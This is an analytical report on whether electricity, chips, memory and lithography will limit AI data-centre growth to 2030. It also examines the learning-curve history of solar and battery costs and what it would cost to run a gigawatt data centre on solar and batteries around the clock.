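A grid operator needs enough firm capacity to meet the highest demand of the year, plus a reserve for breakdowns. Any capacity beyond that can serve new data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that this spare capacity is already close to zero across the United States and will turn negative by 2027. In PJM's auction for 2027–28, the supply on offer fell about 6.5 GW short of the target. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest single AI training runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030, so one run could need as much power as the whole shortfall.

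New electricity supply is arriving slowly. SemiAnalysis expects American companies to add less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. They will also add more than 20 GW of solar panels and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but grid operators count only a small part of that as firm capacity. Total firm capacity grows by about 15 GW a year, and homes and factories need some of it. New data centres in 2026 alone could draw 21 GW. Data centres have so far relied on the grid's spare capacity, which is no longer available to others once they use it.

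The firm expects the US to be adding 84 GW of data centres a year by 2030. If additions rose steadily to that level, they would total about 260 GW over five years, more than twice the 120 GW the IEA expects the whole world to add by the end of the decade. If the IEA is right, the American power shortage would be much milder.

By official counts, China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 49 GW. China uses more than twice as much electricity, so it added nearly four times as much capacity relative to its use. Solar and wind made up over four-fifths of China's total, which includes rooftop panels, while the US total leaves most of them out. But the remaining 70 GW or so, mainly coal, gas and hydropower, was still several times the gas-fired capacity the United States now adds each year. The technology analyst Rui Ma visited China's AI centres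 in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main grid in Texas, a state that was supposed to be the easy place to build. The same day ERCOT, which runs the grid, stopped approving the start-up of data centres that draw 75 MW or more. It also suspended Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new customers. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported that ERCOT had already planned some audits, but Abbott changed their timing and added requirements.

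The order responded to a queue of requests for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, in a state whose record demand is a little over 90 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. In September ERCOT provisionally put 66 GW of projects in its top category and excluded 302 GW from the study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. To enter the study, most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a gigawatt data centre that is $50 million, or about 0.1% of the project's cost, so it deters only the weakest proposals.

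Abbott ordered a second pause on 21 September, telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits requested by data centres. The regulator was issuing them again by 16 November, and some news stories reported that Texas had lifted its freeze. But as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. Its audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

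The pause has lasted about four months so far, which is short compared with the wait for a turbine, but developers can plan around a known four-year delay more easily than around an order with no end date. The order may not apply to projects that generate all their own power or lie in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The possible exemption for self-powered projects gives developers another reason to build their own power plants.

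### Private gas plants

SemiAnalysis has counted binding orders for 75 GW of "behind the meter" generators for AI data centres, meaning generators on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Buyers placed about 20 GW of these orders in the second quarter of 2026. Most developers plan to use the generators until they get a grid connection, but some, including Meta at a site in Ohio, do not plan to connect at all.

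With turbines sold out, many buyers have turned to piston engines, which work like very large car engines and run on gas. A campus in Texas that will serve OpenAI has more than 500 of them, each producing 4.25 MW. Ordinary utilities rarely want these engines, so AI companies face less competition for them. Manufacturers are also expanding quickly. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

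Running an AI data centre on its own small grid is difficult. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' power use jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. Such jumps can wear out a turbine's shaft, so the company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. AI companies have made the task easier by accepting less reliable power. Many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for only 99% availability and have no backup generators.

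Orders for private power plants still far exceed what is running. By the end of 2026, private plants will power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in American data centres.

### Is power only a nuisance?

Researchers at Epoch AI, among others, argue that electricity will not stop the growth of AI, because AI companies can outbid almost anyone for it. They estimate that a gas plant that can run a gigawatt data centre costs about $3.5 billion, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, which puts the data centre itself at about $30 billion, including chips. Holbrook and colleagues put the power plant at about $5 billion. On these figures, the power plant adds about 12–17% to the cost of the data centre.

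Waiting for power can cost a data centre's owner more than overpaying for it. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, is confident that American power supply can keep growing. In the March 2026 podcast interview *Dylan Patel*, he put the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year. At that price, an owner who spends an extra $5 billion by paying double for a power plant recovers the money if the data centre opens just over six months sooner.

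Holbrook and colleagues go much further and claim that selling access to AI models can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, so that a power plant pays for itself in 20 days. That seems far too high for the industry as a whole. In the March interview, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need about four gigawatts to earn another $60 billion, which is $15 billion per gigawatt. But the argument holds without the larger figure, because even the rental price justifies paying a great deal to save time.

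Its weakness is that when turbine factories are full, a company that pays more takes another buyer's place, and the total supply of power stays the same. High prices raise the total only over several years, as manufacturers expand, and they do not speed up decisions by courts or governors. The growth of engine manufacturing suggests that the optimists are right about equipment. Whether permits and pipelines can keep up will be clearer in 2027 and 2028, when developers want most of the equipment to start running.

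### Where chip-making is stuck

Chips were already the tighter limit in early 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), also published by SemiAnalysis. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, described the same situation on an earnings call quoted in Stratechery, a technology newsletter. When he asked cloud companies about electricity, they replied that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Customers have a reason to tell a supplier to make more, but they were also spending heavily on whatever they could get. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

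In 2026, the main AI processors are all moving to N3, a generation of TSMC's manufacturing that phones and laptops also use. TSMC cannot just install more machines, because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory floor that chip-making requires. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years. TSMC also reacted late. The AI boom began at the end of 2022, but the company's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

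AI companies can still get more chips by taking capacity from phone-makers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would raise the number of AI wafers by more than 40%, even if TSMC added no capacity. Taking all the remaining N3 wafers after that would add only another 16%. Reallocating wafers doesn't increase the total number of chips made, so it does little for McCluskey's scenarios, which depend on total output.

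Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory on one base, was the tightest step in 2024 and 2025. That constraint has since eased, according to Chiam and colleagues and to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. TSMC can send some of the work to other companies, and Intel offers an alternative.

Memory production is harder to expand. The chairman of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix, said in March that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). A new Samsung plant in South Korea and a $9.6 billion Micron plant in Japan are due to start production in 2028. In August SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted the shortage would last until the end of 2030, according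 to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

AI makes the shortage worse because it uses high-bandwidth memory, which needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. Weaker sales of phones and computers help a little, but Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in consumer shipments would free capacity equal to only about 3% of total DRAM demand.

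SK Hynix's accounts show that the present memory shortage is real. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. But memory makers also gain from predictions of a long shortage, because worried customers sign contracts early. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company has already sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements.

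The company has enough money to expand faster. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of that single quarter's profit. It may be cautious because earlier memory booms ended in gluts, and a factory it starts now would open after prices had peaked.

### How fast can physical output grow?

By 2030 the limit may move to the machines that print the chips. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines make the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. According to Patel's figures, recorded in Kandek's notes (2026), a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest processors requires about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from an older process and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Printing them takes about 3.5 EUV machines working for a year.

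The industry has about 300 of these machines. ASML ships roughly 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030, when the total would be about 700, according to 2ooks, in *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, another summary of Patel's interview. That sets an upper limit on AI chips:

700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 GW a year

The real figure would be lower, because phones and other computers also need EUV machines. Still, 200 GW a year is far more than anyone is making now, so lithography does not yet stop AI chip production from growing quickly.

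It is a tighter limit on the industry as a whole. Going from 300 machines to 700 by the end of 2030 is a 2.3-fold increase, or about 20% a year. In the 30% scenario, chip output would rise about 3.5-fold over the same period, so each machine would have to contribute about 50% more through faster printing and better chip designs, which seems achievable. In the 100% scenario, output would rise about 27-fold, and each machine would have to contribute more than eleven times as much.

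Other measures give similar rates. Wafer area grew by about 11% in the first nine months of 2026, memory output is probably growing by about 18% this year, and SEMI's forecast implies that spending on chip-making equipment will grow by about 19% a year to 2028. The industry can probably increase the physical volume of advanced chips by 15–25% a year until 2030, and better chips could raise the growth of real output to 30% a year. These figures give no evidence that output could double every year.

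### Which limit binds, and where

Prices help show which input is scarcer, because buyers who need both chips and power bid up the one they cannot get. The extra dollars buyers pay per gigawatt are a better guide than percentage increases, which can mislead. PJM's price for firm capacity rose by more than 800% in a single year, according to Washington Examiner's *America has the chips. Here’s what it’s missing in race with China*, but it started very low and is only part of a small electricity bill.

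2ooks puts memory at 30% of big technology companies' investment. At that share, a data centre that costs $45 billion per gigawatt includes $13.5 billion of memory per gigawatt. If memory prices are now 2.25 times their 2025 level, as Gartner forecast for DRAM, about $7.5 billion of that is the price increase, which is more than a private power plant would cost. This probably overstates the effect, since contract prices for high-bandwidth memory have risen less. The comparison also misses part of the power shortage, because utilities usually make customers wait instead of charging them more. Even so, buyers are paying more to overcome the memory shortage than they would pay to generate all their own electricity.

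Worldwide, memory and advanced processors are the tighter limit in late 2026. In the United States, electricity supply determines where a company can build and often when, but companies are still finding places to run nearly all the chips they can buy. In 2024 and 2025, the main constraint was instead power and data centres.

McCluskey expected China to take the lead if America failed to build enough power. China has the power but lacks the advanced chips it would need. Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and Nvidia needs a licence to sell advanced processors there. Extra power plants will not let China overtake the United States in AI computing until Chinese companies can make comparable chips in large numbers or the controls loosen.

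In the United States, electricity could become the tighter limit again around 2028. The new memory plants should open that year, and if SemiAnalysis is right, the grid's spare capacity will be gone by then. If only half of the 75 GW of private generators on order are running by the end of 2030, they would add about 9 GW a year, and the grid would add another 15 GW of firm capacity a year. The combined 24 GW a year would be enough to keep adding data centres at the 2026 rate if other customers take very little of it, but not enough to increase that rate.

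Data centres could delay that point by using less grid power for a limited number of hours a year, when demand is highest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the existing grid could then serve tens of gigawatts more. Texas has drawn up rules for this. For example, a data centre with its own generators might run at 1,000 MW but never take more than 100 MW from the grid. PJM has a new fast track in which it studies power-plant connections in about ten months.

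Investors already fear that bottlenecks in data-centre construction will slow AI spending. According to Ganglani, this was part of the reason SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak by late October. If they did slow spending, the memory shortage could end well before 2030, because customers would have nowhere to plug in the chips.

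## How far have solar and battery costs fallen, and will they keep falling?

Building a solar plant cost 88% less in 2025 than in 2010, and installing a large grid battery cost about 95% less. Battery prices rose in 2026, but solar plants and batteries will probably both get cheaper over the next decade, though more slowly than before. Changes in these costs make little difference to the cost of an AI data centre today, but they would matter more in the later years of McCluskey's scenarios, once chips are cheap and plentiful.

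### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright published a paper on what determines the cost of aeroplanes. It is the origin of Wright's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is everything an industry has ever made, and the percentage is the learning rate. If a product cost *C*₀ when the industry had made *x*₀ units, then after *x* units:

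cost = *C*₀ × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. If panels cost $100 each when the industry has made a thousand of them, they cost $80 at two thousand and $64 at four thousand. After ten doublings, at about a million panels, they cost $10.70 (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107), a fall of almost nine-tenths. The next 20% fall requires making about a million more panels, whereas the first required only a thousand more.

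Wright looked only at better ways of making a fixed design, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). The designs of solar panels and batteries have changed a great deal, so their learning rates also include the effects of research, larger factories and cheaper materials. Wright's law fits the cost of Ford's Model T quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). Learning rates of 10–20% are typical across industries.

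### How well the law predicts

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law with rival forecasting rules, using records of 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, forecast the years that followed, and checked the forecasts against what happened. One rival was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year however much the industry makes. Another used only the current rate of production, as a measure of economies of scale. The rest combined experience with time or scale, or applied Wright's law with a delay.

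*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes findings that Wright's law gave the best cost forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew by about 2.5% for each year further into the future, measured as the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated the likely size of errors in such forecasts. They treated each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock, and tested the model on 53 technologies. After adjusting for how much each technology's cost normally fluctuates, they found that the errors followed the same pattern in all of them. A forecaster can therefore use a technology's past fluctuations to estimate a range for its future cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) did the same for Wright's law and found it only slightly more accurate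 than Moore's. When one rule predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too.

Way and colleagues (2022) used Wright's law to make probability forecasts of solar and battery costs. Such forecasts can span a wide range, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the world keeps installing solar panels at the 2025 rate, the learning rate is 20%, and random shocks move the cost up or down by about 10% in a typical year. The central forecast is then that costs will fall 31% by 2035, but there is about a one-in-three chance that they will fall by either less than 5% or more than 50%.

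The two laws are hard to tell apart because production has usually grown at a fairly steady rate. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and a 20% learning rate lowers cost by 8% a year. Moore's law with an 8% yearly fall gives the same forecast. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes, as it would if AI companies ordered huge numbers of extra panels. Under Wright's law those orders would make panels cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law they would make no difference. The historical record favours Wright's law, but too weakly to settle which is right.

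### Current prices

The 2025 solar and grid-battery figures in the next table come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the yearly cost report of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The agency's 2024 figures are in Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*. Battery-pack prices come from yearly surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF, including *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Entries with "about" are calculated from the percentage falls in these sources.

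| World average | 2010 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar plant, per kW | about $5,500 | $708 | $667 | – |
| Solar electricity, per MWh | about $400 | $44 | $44 | – |
| Four-hour grid battery, installed, per kWh | $2,634 | $197 | $140 | – |
| Battery pack for any use, per kWh | about $1,500 | $115 | $108 | $117 |
| Battery pack for grid or building storage, per kWh | – | $125 | $70 | $89 |

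A battery pack is only part of a storage system. Tesla's Megapack 3, which includes the inverter, cooling and controls, costs about $278 per kWh before installation, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The supply of solar electricity in the table also varies with sunlight. IRENA puts the cost of solar with enough batteries to reach 95% reliability at $54–82 per MWh in very sunny places. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) compares this with more than $100 per MWh for new gas plants worldwide.

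Developers installed a record 511 GW of solar in 2025, which brought the world total to 2,392 GW. Storage is growing faster. BloombergNEF expects 188 GW of new storage in 2026, with a capacity of 535 GWh, according to pv magazine Deutschland's *BNEF prognostiziert 209 Gigawatt neue Batteriespeicher-Leistung weltweit 2027* (2026). That is 45% more than in 2025, but the firm expects installations to grow only 11% in 2027.

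These figures allow a rough check on solar's learning rate. The world had about 40 GW of solar in 2010, so capacity has doubled 5.9 times since then. Plant costs fell 88% over those doublings, which gives a learning rate of about 30%. In 2025 alone, capacity grew 27%, or a third of a doubling, and plant costs fell 6%. That gives a rate of about 16%, although a single year is weak evidence.

Battery prices have fallen about as much as Wright's law would predict. The average pack cost $151 per kWh in 2022, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. After inflation, the 2026 price is about 30% lower. Cumulative production probably grew three- to fourfold over those four years. At a learning rate of 18%, an estimate BloombergNEF has published, that growth would have cut the price by 27–33%. The decline was much less steady than the law suggests, with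 prices falling 20% in 2024 and rising in 2026.

### Why battery prices rose in 2026

The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 5% in 2026 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, the second yearly increase since BloombergNEF's records began in 2010. The 5% is after adjusting for inflation, according to TMTPost's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%*. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that the 2025 price was $108, or about $111 in 2026 dollars. Prices rose by 23% for storage packs but only 2% for electric car packs.

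Buyers wanted far more storage than manufacturers expected, especially in China, and the lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells used in most storage batteries became scarce. At the start of 2026, lithium cost more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to the IEA, partly because the battery company CATL had suspended work at a large mine. China also reduced its tax rebate on battery exports and introduced a consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries. In North America, tariffs and local production raised costs further.

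In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected battery pack prices to fall to $105 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). That is about $108 in 2026 dollars, and the actual price was 8% higher.

The rise already seems to be reversing. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, said prices peaked in early 2026 and have been falling since. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, she told Kothari that shortages and policy changes rarely alter the five- or ten-year trend. BloombergNEF expects the world average to fall in 2027. China plans to abolish its remaining export rebate in January 2027 and raise the consumption tax later that year, which will push prices up.

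Even after the rise, storage packs cost about 30% less than in 2024. The increase of about $17 per kWh adds roughly $240 million to the price of the batteries needed to run a gigawatt data centre through an ordinary night, which is half a percent of the data centre's cost. The shortage is more worrying for AI companies than the price, because a 45% rise in installations caused it, and installations grow far faster than that in McCluskey's 100% scenario.

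Sodium batteries could make the industry less dependent on lithium, but they are still more expensive. Chinese sodium cells cost $80 per kWh in 2026, compared with $58 for lithium (LFP) cells, according to Joule Post.

### Prices that may not last

Solar panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, much faster than Wright's law can explain. A fall of that size would take almost five doublings of capacity at a 20% learning rate, or three at 30%, but the world's solar capacity only roughly doubled in that time. Dardour and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to Chinese manufacturers, who built so many factories that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production.

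If learning alone had lowered prices, one doubling would have cut them by 20–30%, and panels at the end of 2024 would have cost at least twice as much as they did. Prices are unlikely to rebound that much, because a silicon shortage had made panels unusually expensive in 2022. But part of the fall came at manufacturers' expense, and that part could reverse if weaker companies close. Investment in clean-technology factories fell by more than half between 2023 and the end of 2025. The Chinese government is trying to consolidate the industry, and in April 2026 it ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products.

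Dardour and colleagues expect these changes and more expensive raw materials to raise the cost of new plants during 2026. The effect on a plant's total cost should be modest. If panels are 30% of the cost, for example, a 20% rise in panel prices makes the plant 6% more expensive.

Battery makers also built too many factories. In 2024 they could make 3.1 TWh of batteries a year, two and a half times what the world bought, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall 20% in 2024*. BloombergNEF found that manufacturers had become more efficient and that their margins dipped only slightly in the first half of 2025, so it rejects the idea that price cuts came simply out of profits. In 2026 the price of storage packs jumped as soon as supply became tight, which suggests that oversupply had been holding prices down. But the price stayed well below its 2024 level, which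 suggests that efficiency had lowered it too.

### Why Americans pay more than the Chinese

New solar plants in the United States produce electricity for about $62 per MWh, compared with $36 in China. Part of the difference is that equipment is cheaper in China, where manufacturers make most of the parts themselves in very large factories and compete fiercely. Four-hour battery systems cost less than $70 per kWh to install in China in 2025, half the world average.

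The rest arises after the equipment leaves the factory. Dardour and colleagues cite permitting delays, waits for grid connections, and the higher cost of everything in the plant besides the panels. Maintenance also costs several times as much in the United States as in the cheapest countries. A US solar developer with a long-term contract pays about 3% a year in interest after inflation, among the lowest rates anywhere, so interest is not a cause.

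Comparing Europe with North America shows how much tariffs affect battery prices. In 2025, packs cost 44% more in North America than in China, and 56% more in Europe. In 2026, the North American price rose 16% to $145 per kWh, 65% above the Chinese price, while the European price fell 4% to $130, 48% above the Chinese price. Like North America, Europe has high wages and imports many of its batteries, but its buyers had better access to cheap Chinese ones.

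These findings largely support Dourado's view that the main obstacle in energy is deployment. Chinese factories can cut their costs as they produce more, but that doesn't speed up American permits. Governments could remove tariffs and speed up permits without any new technology, so American costs could fall even if solar panels never improved again.

World averages therefore make solar look cheaper than it is for many buyers. Excluding China, the average cost of solar electricity rises from $44 to $55 per MWh. In the United States, where gas is cheap, solar also competes with new gas plants that produce electricity for about $53 per MWh. But solar can be built sooner. Dardour and colleagues say a developer with permits and a grid connection can usually build a solar and battery plant within one or two years. They say the wait for many gas turbine models can reach five to seven years, even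 longer than SemiAnalysis's estimate.

### The next ten years

IRENA projects that the world average cost of building a solar plant will fall another 41% by 2035, to roughly $390 per kW. That is about half the percentage fall since 2010. The agency calls the projection indicative because trade policy or supply problems could easily change it.

Solar costs would fall more slowly even if each doubling of total installed capacity kept cutting them by the same percentage (the learning rate), because doublings are becoming less frequent. If the world installs 511 GW a year until 2035, total capacity will reach about 7,500 GW, which is 1.65 doublings. Plant costs would then fall by 31% at a 20% learning rate and by 44% at a 30% rate. IRENA's projection is near the top of this range, so it would require annual installations to grow or the learning rate to stay high.

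Demand from AI would speed up the doublings only a little. Altman's gigawatt-a-week factory would require 260 GW of panels a year, which would raise the total to 10,100 GW by 2035. At a 20% learning rate, plant costs would fall by 37%, compared with 31% without that demand.

Cheaper plants also do not guarantee cheaper electricity. Plant costs fell by 6% in 2025, but the cost of solar electricity did not change, because developers paid more for capital and new plants had slightly lower capacity factors. Solar is very sensitive to interest rates because there is no fuel to buy, so nearly all the spending comes at the start. Consider a plant that costs $667 per kW, runs for 25 years at the average capacity factor of 16%, and produces 1,400 kWh a year per kilowatt. Repaying the cost of construction takes:

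- $27 per MWh at a real interest rate of 3%
- $52 per MWh at 10%
- $143 per MWh at 30%

The last rate might be realistic in the future McCluskey describes, though it would be absurd today. If the economy grew by 30% a year, investors could earn very high returns elsewhere and would expect the same from a solar plant. Raising the required return from 3% to 30% multiplies the cost of solar electricity by five, enough to cancel the savings from seven doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate. The costs of batteries and nuclear plants would rise in the same way. Gas plants would be affected less, because much of their cost is fuel, which owners pay for as they burn it. Faster construction and shorter payback times would reduce the effect, but the usual forecasts of solar costs omit it because they assume ordinary growth.

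### Shulman's extrapolation

In 2020 Carl Shulman asked how cheap solar could become if the economy grew large enough to produce 5,000 times as much solar energy, which is 12.3 doublings. He estimated that the cost would fall about 15-fold at a 20% learning rate and about 75-fold at 30%; calculating from those rates gives 15.5-fold and 80-fold. He considered both rates because older data suggested 20% or a little more, while the energy analyst Ramez Naam had found 30–40% in more recent data and used 30% for his forecasts.

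Solar power has never had an expansion close to this size. The world had about 700 GW of solar in 2020. At 200 watts per square metre, 5,000 times that capacity would cover 17.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than Russia. Developers would run out of cheap, sunny land near their customers and have to build in worse places, including on the sea. Shulman expected this to raise costs.

Applying his larger figure to today's plants also gives a price that is hard to believe. A plant that costs $667 per kW would cost about $9 per kW. Each kilowatt needs about five square metres of panels, so the glass, cells, steel, wiring, land and labour together would have to cost less than $2 per square metre. With the 15-fold fall, they would have to cost about $9 per square metre, which is still very low but less obviously impossible.

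The extrapolation treats a solar plant as one product with one learning rate, but panel prices have fallen much faster than some of a developer's other costs. The next table separates panels from the other costs, assuming for illustration that panels now make up 30% of the cost of a plant. Each entry shows how many times cheaper the whole plant becomes after 12.3 doublings.

| Fall in non-panel costs per doubling | Panels fall 20% per doubling | Panels fall 30% per doubling |
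|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times cheaper | 1.4 times cheaper |
| 5% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 15.5 | 20 |

The learning rate of the panels has little effect on the cost of the plant unless the other costs fall quickly too. Even free panels would reduce the plant's cost by only a factor of 1.4 if the other costs stayed the same.

Past cost declines support Shulman more than the upper rows suggest. A plant cost about $5,500 per kW in 2010 and costs $667 now. If everything except the panels made up only a third of the 2010 cost, or about $1,800, that part has fallen by at least 64%, or at least 16% per doubling. This pace may be hard to sustain. More efficient panels have reduced the land, steel and labour needed per kilowatt, but there is a limit to how much further this can go. Commercial panels convert a little over 20% of sunlight, and the best laboratory cells convert about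 39% without lenses or mirrors, so higher efficiency can roughly halve the area once more. Construction has also shifted towards China, which installed 315 of the 511 GW added in 2025. That shift lowered the world average cost without making plants cheaper in any one country.

Shulman did not expect the learning curve to cause such an expansion on its own. He thought a tenfold cut in electricity prices would make people use several times as much, far short of 5,000 times. Cheap solar power would also do little to make panels cheaper. If energy is 20% of the cost of making panels, halving its price cuts that cost by 10%. The cheaper panels then lower energy prices a little, which cuts the cost by another 1%. He expected the larger falls in cost to come from AI and robots, which would create the extra demand and take over much of the labour.

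Chip growth needs far fewer than 12 doublings in the next few years. In the 100% scenario, data centres would use up to 15,500 TWh in 2030. That would take about 11,000 GW of new panels, bringing total capacity to 5.6 times today's, or 2.5 doublings. Plant costs would then fall by 43% at a 20% learning rate and 59% at 30%. If costs were split as in the table and non-panel costs fell by 10% per doubling, plant costs would fall by about 30%. But buyers would get these lower costs only if factories and mines could keep up with orders, and in 2026 a much smaller surge in demand raised the price of storage batteries by nearly a quarter.

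## Can solar panels and batteries run a data centre day and night?

In a sunny desert, solar panels and batteries can supply a data centre for about 97% of the year, at roughly $70–115 per megawatt-hour. Covering the remaining hours costs far more. In a cloudy northern city, the same equipment would leave the data centre short of power for more than a third of the year. Most practical designs therefore include gas generators or have the data centre do less work in bad weather.

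### Sizing a system for one gigawatt

A data centre with a constant load of 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. In a sunny place, panels that turn to follow the sun average about 25% of their maximum output, so 4 GW of panels produce just enough on an average day:

4 GW × 25% × 24 hours = 24 GWh

The batteries have to deliver 14 GWh during a 14-hour night. If they return 90% of the energy that goes into them, the panels must put in 15.6 GWh. That raises the daily total to 25.6 GWh, which takes 4.3 GW of panels.

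The system needs a further margin for winter, cloud and the capacity that batteries lose as they age. Winter nights in the mid-latitudes last about 15 hours, according to a guest post in Carbon Brief, so panels that match the load over a whole year fall short in December. A realistic system has about 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries, the size that the energy think tank Ember uses in its calculations.

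At the 2025 world average prices, this system costs $6.4 billion:

| Part | Size | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar plant | 6 GW | $667 per kW | $4.0 billion |
| Batteries, installed | 17 GWh | $140 per kWh | $2.4 billion |

Suppose the panels last 25 years, the batteries last 15, and maintenance costs 2% of the purchase price each year. At a real interest rate of 5%, the owner pays about $640 million a year. If the system covers 97% of the load, it delivers 8.5 TWh a year, so each megawatt-hour costs $75. That rises to $104 at a rate of 10%, and to about $240 at 30%, the return in McCluskey's fast-growing economy.

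The higher Texas prices in S&amp;P Global's *Data center power* (2026), which are in 2028 dollars, would bring the same system to $10.3 billion.

### Las Vegas, Muscat and Birmingham

Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) uses real weather data to simulate this 6 GW and 17 GWh system in several cities. It estimates the cost in Las Vegas at $104 per MWh, down from $132 a year earlier. The last column of the table assumes equipment costs the same everywhere and spreads that cost over the energy each city would get.

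| City | Share of a constant 1 GW supply | Cost per MWh supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat, Oman | 99% | $102 |
| Las Vegas, United States | 97% | $104 |
| Birmingham, England | 62% | $163 |

Ember's battery price was $165 per kWh, excluding installation and grid connection, according to TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember*. Prices fell to $72 per kWh in a 2025 Saudi auction. For a 17 GWh system, the difference is $1.6 billion.

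Birmingham's main problem is winter, so more batteries would not help much. If panels there average 3% of their maximum output in December, 6 GW of them supply only 0.18 GW, and the data centre falls about 610 GWh short over the month. Batteries that could store that much energy from the summer would cost $85 billion. Building 33 GW of panels instead would cost $22 billion, half the price of the data centre, and most of their summer output would go to waste.

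*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, considers hydrogen as an extra store of energy. Wind is a simpler addition, since it often blows when the sun is weak. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *24/7 renewables*, estimate that wind turbines and batteries at a windy site in Namibia can meet 95% of a constant load for $95 per MWh, or $60 if solar panels are added.

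Some cost estimates are lower but assume a less demanding service. Ember later estimated that solar power costs $76 per MWh when batteries move half of the daytime output to other hours, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Ember stressed that this is not constant supply, which needs more panels and storage to get through cloudy weeks.

### Why the last few per cent cost most

Dardour and colleagues simulated a 100 MW solar plant in Las Vegas hour by hour. They matched it with a constant load that uses as much energy over the year as the plant produces. They then computed the cheapest equipment for a chosen reliability (the share of the year's demand that the system meets).

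With batteries alone, the system meets 80% of demand for less than $80 per MWh. Above about 86%, the cost rises so steeply that Dardour and colleagues call it a "battery wall". Batteries only move energy from one hour to another, but the simulated plant produces no more over a year than the load uses, so covering dim winter days would require storing energy from sunnier months.

Extra panels are a cheaper way past this limit, because they produce some power even under cloud. With 62 MW of them and 592 MWh of batteries, the system reaches 95% at $113 per MWh. The original panels account for $43 of that, the batteries for $40 and the extra panels for $29. Dardour and colleagues project that falling equipment prices will cut the total to $77 per MWh by 2030 and $59 by 2035.

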